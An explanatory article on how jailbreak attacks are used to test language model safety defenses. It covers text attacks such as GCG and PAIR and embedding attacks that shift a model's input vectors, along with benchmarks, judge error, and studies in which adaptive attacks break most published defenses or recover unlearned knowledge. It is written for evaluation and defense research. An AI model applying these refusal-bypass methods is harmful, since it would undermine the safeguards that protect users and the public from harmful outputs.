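# Text attacks and embedding attacks as tests of language model safety defenses

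## Tokens, embeddings and how safety defenses are tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers of chat assistants train these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for working malware or instructions for making a drug, but users keep finding ways around that training. Researchers have responded with safety defenses, which are further training or added components meant to keep a model declining when someone tries to trick it. Testers attack a defense to learn whether it works. A text attack changes the words of the request. An embedding attack changes the numbers into which the model converts those words, and it can use numbers that no words would produce.

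### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a user types "My grandma makes the best apple" and the model continues the text. The prompt is an example sentence from *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) with its last word removed. The paper gives a mathematical description of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary contains common words, fragments of words, and enough single characters to spell any text. Using only single letters would make sequences very long, and using only whole words would require an enormous list that still lacked newly coined words. A tokenizer might cut the example into seven tokens: "My", "grand", "ma", "makes", "the", "best", "apple". Each token has a number, its token ID.

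The model uses that number to look up a column in the embedding matrix, a table of learned numbers with one column for each token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of size $V$ and columns of length $d$, the matrix $E$ has $d$ rows and $V$ columns, and token $v$ enters the model as the vector

$$e = E[:, v].$$

This vector is the token's embedding. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and embeddings of length 8,192, while Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens and embeddings of length 5,376. (Serret stores the embeddings as rows, which changes only the notation.) Llama's embedding matrix holds about a billion numbers, and the seven tokens of the example become seven vectors of 8,192 numbers each.

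Typed text can place only 128,000 different vectors at any position in the Llama model's input, one for each column of the embedding matrix. These vectors are scattered points in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and no tokens lie between them. Embedding attacks depend on the rest of the network being able to process any vector in that space, including those that match no token.

Many models next add a second vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise word order would make no difference. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets a token take in information from its context. The layer computes a query vector $q$ for the current token, and a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for each context token $t$. It then weights the values by how well the keys match the query:

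$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}})}, \qquad \tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

where $d_{\text{attn}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A mask blocks every later token, so the vector for "ma" can draw on "My" and "grand" but never on "apple". A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. What comes out of a layer is a new vector for every token, a hidden state, and the next layer starts from it. By the upper layers the hidden state at "apple" can carry something about a grandmother and about "best". Researchers also call these inner vectors latent, and an attacker with full access to the model can shift them too.

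After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, a step that *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calls de-embedding. The softmax function, which also produced the attention weights above, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. In the example, "pie" might get 0.8 and "tart" 0.05 (invented figures). The program running the model either picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

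### Refusals and jailbreaks

A model trained only to predict the next token will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further on examples and human ratings of good behavior, including examples of requests it should decline. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and does not carry it out. After such a request, the model gives far higher probability to tokens that begin an apology than to tokens that begin a compliant answer.

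*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) bases its attack on a model's tendency to continue agreeably once it has begun its response with an agreeable phrase. An attacker may therefore need to influence only the first few words of the response. A jailbreak is any change to the input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise decline. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines one as a transformation $\tau$ that maps a harmful prompt $P$ to a new prompt $P'$. If $\tau$ leaves the prompt unchanged, the tester is making the harmful request directly, and testers report that case as a baseline.

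### HarmBench, the judge and the attack success rate

To compare defenses, testers need to use the same harmful requests each time. HarmBench supplies 510 of them, 400 text-only and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests by hand that would violate laws or widely held norms. They removed or reworded requests that many people might make for good reasons. Of the text requests, 200 stand alone, 100 refer to an accompanying passage and 100 ask for copyrighted material. The full set is split into 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and attacks and defenses may not be tuned on the test requests.

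Testers then have a judge decide whether each of the thousands of answers is harmful. The judge is usually another language model that reads the request and the answer and outputs yes or no. For most requests, HarmBench uses a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. For copyright requests, they check the answer against stored fingerprints of the protected text. They count an answer as harmful if the model exhibited the requested behavior or clearly tried to. Malicious code counts even if it would not run, because the test is about the model's safety training, not its programming skill.

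The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by the judge. If a tester attacks a model on 40 requests and the judge marks 4 answers as harmful, the ASR is 10%. In symbols, with $x_i$ the attacked prompt for request $y_i$, $f$ the model and $c$ the judge, which returns 1 or 0,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

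*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used only the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set because the attacks take so much computation. Each answer therefore moves the attack success rate (ASR) by 2.5 percentage points. Even if the 40 were a random sample from a larger pool, 4 successes in 40 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 23% (a 95% interval), so a small gap between two defenses is weak evidence that one is better.

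The ASR also depends on how the tester counts successes. If one attack succeeds on 4 of 40 requests and a second on 6, with 2 requests in common, the at-least-one ASR is 8 of 40, or 20%, although neither attack alone exceeds 15%. Repeated tries also raise the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 chances per request and its rival had one. If a request has a 1% chance of yielding a harmful answer on each try, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, about 98%. Mazeika and colleagues found that ASRs based on matching set phrases shifted by up to 30% with the number of tokens the model generated, and they fixed the length at 512.

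Judges make mistakes as well. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR one should expect as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The second term grows as defenses improve, because nearly all the answers are then harmless. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench judge with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 answers. The judge caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Those figures imply an FPR of about 16%, and at that rate a true ASR of 10% would be measured as roughly 24%. The real distortion is probably smaller, because a flat refusal is easier to classify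 than the mixed answers in Gao's sample. Three general chat models that Gao prompted to act as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, so an ASR from one of them could be misleadingly low.

A judge's error can differ between systems, so it can change how two defenses rank. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems' answers.

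Attacks can make judging harder still. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labelers rated 6,642 answers from four models, most of them under attack. Common judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The labelers saw only answers that one automatic judge had flagged, which removes the easy refusals and makes the task harder than ordinary scoring. The result therefore suggests that judges are unreliable on doubtful cases, but it does not measure their overall accuracy. The sample also contained no models hardened by defense training. The researchers suspect that judges may do worse on circuit breakers, a defense that can push a model into garbled output when it starts to produce something harmful.

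### The threat model

An attack success rate (ASR) means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker was allowed to do. The threat model has to cover three questions.

Tests differ in what they let the attacker change. Some let the attacker only append a suffix to a fixed request, and others let the attacker rewrite the whole request. Schwinn and colleagues also list the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the user's text), images or audio where the model accepts them, and the embeddings themselves as things an attacker might change. People who use a model through a company's interface can normally send only text. Changing embeddings requires running the model oneself, which anyone can do once a developer has published its weights. An embedding change found on one model does not carry over directly to another, because each has its own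 embedding space.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the probability of a given answer. Without the weights, the attacker can only work from the model's answers, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it works on the target.

Text attacks are limited in the number of tokens, search steps and tries they can use. Embedding attacks can also be limited by a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the farthest each vector may move from its starting point, though some have no such limit.

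Small differences in the threat model can undo a defense. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a defense with a mathematical guarantee, in which a second model inspected every substring of the user's text and the system refused if any substring looked harmful. The guarantee assumed that the harmful request had to appear somewhere in the prompt. They replaced the words that made the request look harmful with innocuous ones and used an automatically optimized string to supply the missing meaning. The second model passed the prompt, and the system gave a harmful answer. The guarantee was still valid within its threat model, which did not cover this attack. They conclude that a narrow threat model makes a defense easier to break once the constraints on the attacker are loosened, and that testers should keep those constraints as loose as possible.

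### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attacks part of the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers, put it in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad W_\theta(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

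Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input from the data $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ for the correct output. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of changes that the threat model permits, and $W_\theta(x,y)$ is the largest loss that any such change can cause on that example. In the inner step of training, the program holds the model fixed and searches $\mathcal{S}$ for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer step, it holds that change fixed and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower the loss. Then it searches again, because the updated model may be vulnerable to a different change.

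If the loss stays small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack can succeed. In practice the search only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked theirs by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were nearly identical, and they took this as evidence that no other gradient-based search would do much better. Their evidence concerns pixels, which can change by tiny amounts, whereas a token such as "apple" can only be replaced by another entry in the vocabulary.

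For language models, Xhonneux and colleagues set two versions of $\mathcal{S}$ side by side. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$,

$$T_{\text{suffix}}(x) = \{\delta \mid x+\delta \in \mathcal{V}^{\,n+m}\}, \qquad T_{\text{cont}}(x) = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{n\times d} \mid \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i\}.$$

In $T_{\text{suffix}}$, the plus sign means that the attacker appends $m$ real tokens. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{102}$ possible suffixes, and the search has to move between them in discrete jumps. In $T_{\text{cont}}$, the attacker adds nothing and shifts each of the prompt's embeddings by at most $\epsilon$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, so the search can follow the gradient continuously, much as it does with pixels. With either set, the inner search for a language model usually tries to make one particular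 harmful answer likely, while the outer update trains the model to refuse anyway.

Some defenses are trained on text attacks and others on embedding attacks. R2D2 trains on suffixes found by the text attack GCG, while continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains on bounded shifts of the embeddings. Training on one set of changes does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it, yet researchers routinely train a defense on one set and score it on the other. A defense can then look strong or weak depending on the test, and two defenses may rank differently under text attacks than under embedding attacks. The main question in this comparison is how far a score against one kind of attack can substitute for a score against the other.

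## How text attacks and embedding attacks work

In most automatic attacks on language models, a tester writes a compliant opening for the answer, then searches for an input that makes the model likely to begin that way. The search changes words in a text attack and vectors in an embedding attack, and the two also differ in how they pick each change.

### The compliant opening

For the request "Explain how to forge a passport", the target might be "Sure, here is how to forge a passport". The model gives each target token a probability, which depends on the input and on the target tokens before it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, take the negative logarithm of the combined probability as the loss. For an input $x$ and a target of $H$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$,

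$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the target has ten tokens, and a safety-trained model gives the first, "Sure", a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.9 (invented figures). The loss is about 7.9, and 6.9 of that comes from "Sure". An attack that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 cuts the loss to about 1.6 and raises the chance that the model produces the whole target from one in 2,600 to about one in five.

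Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. Many different answers would satisfy the request, so the one the tester writes may be unlikely for that model. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted attacks that work on many. If the target were only the word "Sure", an input that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word likely. Repeating the request in the target ties the opening to the harmful subject. The attack then relies on the model's tendency to continue agreeably once it has begun that way.

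The loss covers only the opening, so an attack can reach a low loss and still get a useless answer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, scored the same answers in two ways. The first counted any answer that contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases as a success. The second counted an answer only if two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both classified it as harmful. They ran an embedding attack on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using 520 requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 83% of requests by the phrase list and 18% by the judges. The disputed answers from their various attacks included bomb instructions that listed flour, water, salt and baking powder, a short fragment repeated hundreds of times, refusals written in Chinese, and a screenplay about hackers in place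 of the requested code.

The phrase list also undercounted harmful answers. On Qwen3 4B, another small open model, one attack had a success rate of 39% by the phrase list and 73% by the judges, because many harmful answers also contained a warning that matched the list.

Still, the loss is a useful guide. When Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama 2 in *Soft Prompt Threats*, lower losses went with more toxic answers. They did not check whether the answers were correct, a gap they describe as common in evaluations of this kind.

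An attack that targets only one opening for the model's response can also make the model look safer than it is. The attack would fail if the model resisted every input that pushed it to begin with "Sure", but the model might still comply after a different opening.

### One step of GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the text attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix, typically 20 tokens long. Each step replaces one token of the suffix. GCG uses the gradient to choose which replacements to try, because trying every token at every position would mean running the model 2.56 million times per step for Llama 3 70B, which has a 128,000-token vocabulary.

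The program first runs the model on the current input, computes the loss, and works backward through the network to get $g_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at suffix position $i$. Replacing the current token $u$ with another token $v$ moves that embedding from one column of the embedding matrix $E$ to another. If the loss behaved like a straight line between the two, it would change by

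$$\Delta_i(v) \approx \big(E[:,v] - E[:,u]\big)^\top g_i.$$

A single backward pass therefore yields an estimate for every possible swap at every position. (Zou and colleagues write this as a gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the current token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The ranking of tokens comes out the same.)

For each position, the program makes a shortlist of the $k$ tokens with the most negative estimates. These estimates are rough because a gradient is accurate only for small movements in the embedding space, and swapping one token for another is a large one. The program therefore builds a batch of candidate suffixes, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist, and runs the model on all of them to get their real losses. The next step starts from the candidate with the lowest loss. The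 published algorithm does this even when that candidate is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the usual settings as 500 steps with 512 candidates each. With Llama 3's vocabulary, each step would test about one in 5,000 of the possible swaps, and a full run would test 256,000 of the roughly $10^{102}$ possible suffixes.

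GCG can also look for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the gradients and losses over several requests, starting with one and adding the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on open models this way, then sent them to commercial models whose weights they did not have. They report success rates on these 2023 models of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% for Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude.

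### Attacks that rewrite the request

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish because the loss does not reward readable text. Paraphrasing attacks use a second language model to rewrite the whole request in ordinary prose. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the second model writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it in response to the target model's answers. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several lines of revision and drops the unpromising ones. PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) applies persuasion techniques to the request, such as an appeal to authority.

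None of these attacks needs gradients, so they work on models that a tester can reach only through a company's interface. They also use relatively few queries. PAIR was designed to find a jailbreak in about twenty, while a full GCG run tries 256,000 suffixes.

Paraphrases and suffixes test different things, because a model could learn to refuse any request that ends in gibberish and still answer the same request inside a plausible story. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested their defenses with GCG, PAIR, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.

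### How a weak search makes a defense look strong

A text attack can fail because no permitted text breaks the model, or because the search missed the texts that do. The attack success rate (ASR) is 0% in both cases.

Zou and colleagues showed how much the search method matters by testing four methods on Vicuna, an open chat model with no special defense. Each method tried to make the model output particular harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance and trying swaps only there, succeeded on 25. PEZ and GBDA succeeded on none, so a tester who used only PEZ would have wrongly concluded that Vicuna was robust.

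A defense can cause the same illusion. If training changes the model so that the gradient no longer points to useful swaps, GCG shortlists poor candidates and stops making progress, although a different search might still succeed.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack for each defense, adapted it to how the defense worked, and did not tightly limit computing power. Against most of the twelve, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

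The automatic attacks by Nasr and colleagues all repeatedly propose candidate prompts, score them against the defended model, and use the best ones to propose more. In the reinforcement learning version, an attacker model has five rounds to improve a prompt, repeats this in 32 separate sessions for each request, and updates its weights according to the scores. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising prompts. The researchers also held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the search attack with the participants on a subset of tasks. The search attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants together succeeded every time.

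One of the twelve defenses, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still follows it. A fixed set of known attacks broke defenses of this kind as rarely as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a defense that trains the model on attack examples, rose from 2% to 96%. RPO adds an optimized protective text to the prompt, but GCG broke it 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack broke it 98% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench.

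This evidence applies only partly to jailbreaks. Ten of the twelve defenses guard against prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect a model that is working for someone else. Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and circuit breakers on HarmBench. They also set out to learn whether a defense would break at all, so their results do not show how much extra work it creates for an attacker.

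The study weakens the case for the common practice of running GCG at its usual settings and treating a low score as proof of robustness. Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defense. They consider gradient-based text attacks unreliable in general and recommend methods that write and revise text directly. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because an attack optimized against an automatic judge can exploit the judge's errors without breaking the model.

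### The signed-gradient update

Embedding attacks avoid much of this search problem. The program has no need for a shortlist, because it can move a vector in any direction and by any amount. Schwinn and colleagues use the update

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}([\,e_{\text{prompt}}\,;\,e^{t}\,])\big).$$

Here $e^t$ holds the attack vectors after $t$ steps, the brackets join them to the embeddings of the request, $\mathcal{L}$ is the same loss on the compliant opening, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function turns each positive number in the gradient into $+1$ and each negative number into $-1$. If the first three coordinates of one vector's gradient were $0.3$, $-0.002$ and $0.0001$, a step with $\alpha = 0.01$ would change those coordinates of the vector by $-0.01$, $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, whereas ordinary gradient descent would hardly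 change the last two.

Schwinn and colleagues tried four update rules and found this rule the most stable. The program updates all the attack vectors at once, whereas GCG changes one token per step. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Three kinds of embedding attack

Researchers use "embedding attack" or "continuous attack" for three different changes to a model's vectors. A model may resist one and fail under another.

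A bounded attack shifts each embedding of the existing prompt by at most $\epsilon$. If a step takes a vector past this limit, the program pulls it back to the limit. Vectors can reach the limit early in the run because a signed step changes every coordinate by $\alpha$, which moves an embedding with 8,192 coordinates a Euclidean distance of about $90\alpha$. Xhonneux and colleagues take ten steps and set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's token embeddings, depending on the model. Each shifted vector therefore stays close to the embedding of the token that the user typed.

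**Free vectors as a suffix.** The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* leaves the request's embeddings unchanged and adds vectors after them that can take any values. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on these vectors because they wanted to know the model's worst-case behavior. In an earlier version of the paper, they explained that changing the request's own embeddings might make the attack overfit to the target opening and degrade the text that followed.

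A hidden-state attack changes vectors inside the network. These vectors already carry information from the context, so the attack can alter how the model represents the request. The changed vectors may not correspond to any possible input, whether text or embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses this kind of attack. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, an early version of LAT searched for any change that made the desired output less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful answer.

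Schwinn and colleagues also describe a "multilayer attack", in which they optimize the input vectors as usual and then convert the hidden states of intermediate layers into tokens, to see whether the answer appears there before the last layer. Despite its name, the attack only reads the hidden states and does not shift them.

### *Soft Prompt Threats*

In experiments published in 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked the open chat models Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, plus versions of Mistral and Llama 3 hardened with circuit breakers. For each HarmBench request, they optimized a suffix of free embedding vectors for 200 steps, or 2,000 steps on the hardened models. They generated an answer at 20 evenly spaced points in each run and counted the request as broken if the HarmBench judge rated at least one answer harmful.

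By that count, the attack succeeded on every request for every model, including Llama 3 70B, which was added to check whether the result held for a larger model. A request counted as a success if at least one of 20 tries worked, so the 100% rate overstates how often any single set of vectors would work. A tester who wants to know whether a model can produce harmful answers at all may still prefer this measure.

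They then optimized one suffix on half of the requests and applied it to the other half. It worked on 91.6% of the new requests for Llama 2 and on more than 96% for both hardened models. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safety training reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 iterations, and the shared suffix reached the same rate after 9. The attack did not make the models' writing less coherent. Answers under attack had lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to a language model.

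Rounding the optimized vectors to the nearest tokens did not produce a working text attack, but Schwinn and colleagues found an indirect way to make one. They attacked Llama 2 with a shared suffix, then asked the compromised model to write 200 plain-text jailbreak prompts for each new request. Those prompts had an attack success rate of 43.6%. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write them.

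Schwinn and colleagues also used the attack to look for knowledge that developers had supposedly removed through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as private data. They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions about the books, together with target openings that did not contain the answers. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6% (2 questions). Under attack, the unlearned model answered up to 30.9% (17 questions).

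The attack worked best with a single set of one or five vectors shared by all the questions. Separate vectors for each question did worse, and so did suffixes of 20 vectors. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that an attack with too much freedom overfits, so the model produces the target opening but then fails to give the right answer. To check whether the vectors also worked on new questions, they optimized them on a quarter of the questions and tested them on the rest, where the score was 28.6%.

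Part of the recovery came from repeated tries. The original model's 34.5% and the unlearned model's 3.6% are scores for one answer per question, while the scores under attack count a question as solved if any of 20 checks gave the right answer, with intermediate layers also read. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model without changing any vectors and got 27.8%. Repeated sampling alone could therefore recover much of the knowledge, and the embedding attack added a few points. Attack and sampling together gave 38.2%, more than the original model scored in one try.

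The effect was clearer with TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model first learns and then unlearns. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the best response. Ordinary prompts scored 0.26 to 0.28, depending on the unlearning method, and every version of the attack scored at least 0.49.

### *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization*

Li and colleagues attack the part of the input that *Soft Prompt Threats* left alone, the embeddings of the request itself. If $X_0$ holds the original embeddings and $X$ the changed ones, their program minimizes

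$$\mathcal{L}(X) + \lambda\,\|X - X_0\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}.$$

The second term penalizes movement away from the original but sets no fixed limit, so the attack has no perturbation radius. The program uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each coordinate, rather than signed steps.

The attack moved the vectors so little that the token nearest to each one was still the original token, for every prompt and every model. These small shifts were enough to turn many refusals into harmful answers. The visible prompt is unchanged, which Li and colleagues present as a form of stealth, but stealth matters little here because anyone who can feed vectors to a model is running it themselves. The result is more useful as evidence that a very small shift away from a request's original vectors can remove a model's refusal.

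The attack runs for up to four rounds of 100 steps each. The first round's target is the compliant opening that comes with the dataset. If the answer still contains a refusal phrase, the program starts again from the original embeddings with a longer target that includes formatting, such as the start of a numbered list. The longer target is meant to make the model continue beyond a polite opening and give a substantive answer.

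Li and colleagues compared their attack with three others on four small open models. The table shows the share of 320 HarmBench requests for which both judges rated the answer harmful.

| Model | Li and colleagues' shift of the prompt | Embedding suffix from *Soft Prompt Threats* | GCG suffix | BEAST suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 49.7% | 33.4% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | 39.4% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
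| Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 24.1% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.0% | 16.9% | 19.4% | 16.9% |

BEAST is a text attack that builds a suffix by beam search, which extends several promising candidates at once and needs no gradients. Li and colleagues' new attack scored highest on all four models, and its lead was larger on AdvBench, where it scored 72% to 79% and no rival scored above 49%. Much of the lead may come from the extra rounds, because each rival had only one. Li and colleagues report separate rounds only by the phrase list, and on that measure the first round alone scored lower than the embedding suffix on three of the four models on both benchmarks. On HarmBench with Llama 2, it scored 54% against 67%. The experiment shows that several targets work better than one, but not whether shifting the request works better than adding a suffix.

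The embedding suffix had a much lower success rate on Llama 2 here than in *Soft Prompt Threats*, 39.4% against 100%. Schwinn and colleagues judged up to 20 answers per request with one judge. Li and colleagues judged one final answer and required two judges to agree. They also included the HarmBench requests that involve long passages or copyrighted text. These choices probably account for much of the gap, although differences in how each team ran the attack may have contributed.

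On Llama 3.2, the embedding suffix did no better than GCG. An embedding suffix can reproduce any text suffix of the same length, so the search or its objective must be the cause. Embedding attacks can therefore also make a model look safer than it is, particularly when they produce a compliant opening with no harmful content after it.

Results also depend on the choice of requests. The new attack failed on all four models for 36% of the HarmBench requests and succeeded on all four for 21%. A small sample with many hard requests would therefore make any defense look good. Li and colleagues tested ordinary chat models and no defenses, so their results don't show how a hardened model would fare.

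### What each attack costs

Researchers usually measure the computation an attack requires in passes through the model. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Each step of an embedding attack needs one of each. A GCG step needs the same two passes for the gradient and 512 more forward passes for the candidates, or 514 in all.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that a GCG attack "with default settings" takes 2,570 passes, 128.5 times as many as the 20 passes their ten-step embedding attack takes. But 2,570 passes cover only five GCG steps, the number Mazeika and colleagues use to improve stored suffixes in each R2D2 training iteration. At the usual 500 steps, GCG needs about 257,000 passes, nearly 13,000 times as many as the ten-step embedding attack. The table counts passes for the other attacks in the same way and leaves out the computation needed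 to generate and judge answers.

| Attack | Steps | Passes per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at its usual length | 500 | about 257,000 |
| GCG as shortened for R2D2 | 5 | 2,570 |
| Li and colleagues' attack, all four rounds | 400 | about 800 |
| Embedding suffix, Schwinn and colleagues | 200 | about 400 |
| Bounded shift, Xhonneux and colleagues | 10 | 20 |

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time, because a computer can process many GCG candidates in parallel and a backward pass takes longer than a forward pass. Even so, Schwinn and colleagues found that their embedding attack was orders of magnitude faster than every text attack they timed.

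Embedding attacks take far less computation than GCG, so a tester can use them to examine a defense more thoroughly. A 200-step embedding attack on all 320 text requests in the HarmBench test set takes about 128,000 passes through the model, half as many as GCG takes for a single request.

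## What robustness to one kind of attack implies about the other

A model that resisted every possible embedding suffix of a given length would also resist every text suffix of that length. This is the only strict implication between the two kinds of attack, and it is hard to use because a tester can try only some of the possible embedding suffixes. A model could resist every text suffix and still fail against embedding attacks, or resist small shifts of the prompt's own vectors and still fail against altered text.

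### Which attacks contain which

Suppose an attacker may append $m$ vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request. A text attacker has to take each vector from the columns of the embedding matrix $E$. An embedding attacker may use any vector of length $d$:

$$S_{\text{text}}(m) = \{(E[:,v_1],\dots,E[:,v_m]) \mid v_i \in \mathcal{V}\}, \qquad S_{\text{emb}}(m) = \mathbb{R}^{d\times m}.$$

Each column of $E$ is itself a vector of length $d$, so $S_{\text{emb}}(m)$ contains all of $S_{\text{text}}(m)$. If nothing in the larger set gets a harmful answer from the model, nothing in the smaller set does either. The loss on the compliant opening follows the same order:

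$$\min_{S_{\text{emb}}(m)} \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \min_{S_{\text{text}}(m)} \mathcal{L}.$$

The argument requires the two tests to match in everything else, including the request, the position of the suffix and the way the program picks tokens. A result for 20 free vectors covers text suffixes of 20 tokens, but not a 40-token suffix or a paraphrasing attack such as PAIR, which rewrites the request itself. To cover every 100-token paraphrase, the tester would have to let the attacker replace the whole prompt with 100 free vectors.

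Robustness to text attacks does not imply robustness to embedding attacks, because a model can refuse after every text suffix and still comply after vectors that match no token. Li and colleagues came close to showing this, since their shifted prompts drew harmful answers even though the text closest to those prompts was still the plain request.

A bounded attack searches a different set, the ball $B_\epsilon$ of inputs in which each of the request's own vectors has moved by at most $\epsilon$. The attack adds no vectors, so $B_\epsilon$ contains no inputs with a suffix. If $\epsilon$ is too small to reach another token's embedding, the only text in $B_\epsilon$ is the original request. In that case, a model that withstands every shift in the ball must refuse the original request, but this doesn't imply that it would refuse any other text.

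### A vocabulary in two dimensions

A bounded embedding attack would cover some changes of wording if its radius reached the embedding of the nearest other token. As a two-dimensional example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, each with an embedding of length 5, and the prompt is the single token "apple".

| Token | Embedding | Distance from "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (3, 4) | 0 |
| pear | (4, 3) | 1.41 |
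| steel | (−3, 4) | 6.00 |
| Tuesday | (0, −5) | 9.49 |

Xhonneux and colleagues trained with radii of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding size, or 0.25 to 0.5 here. Even at 0.5, the ball around "apple" is far too small to contain "pear".

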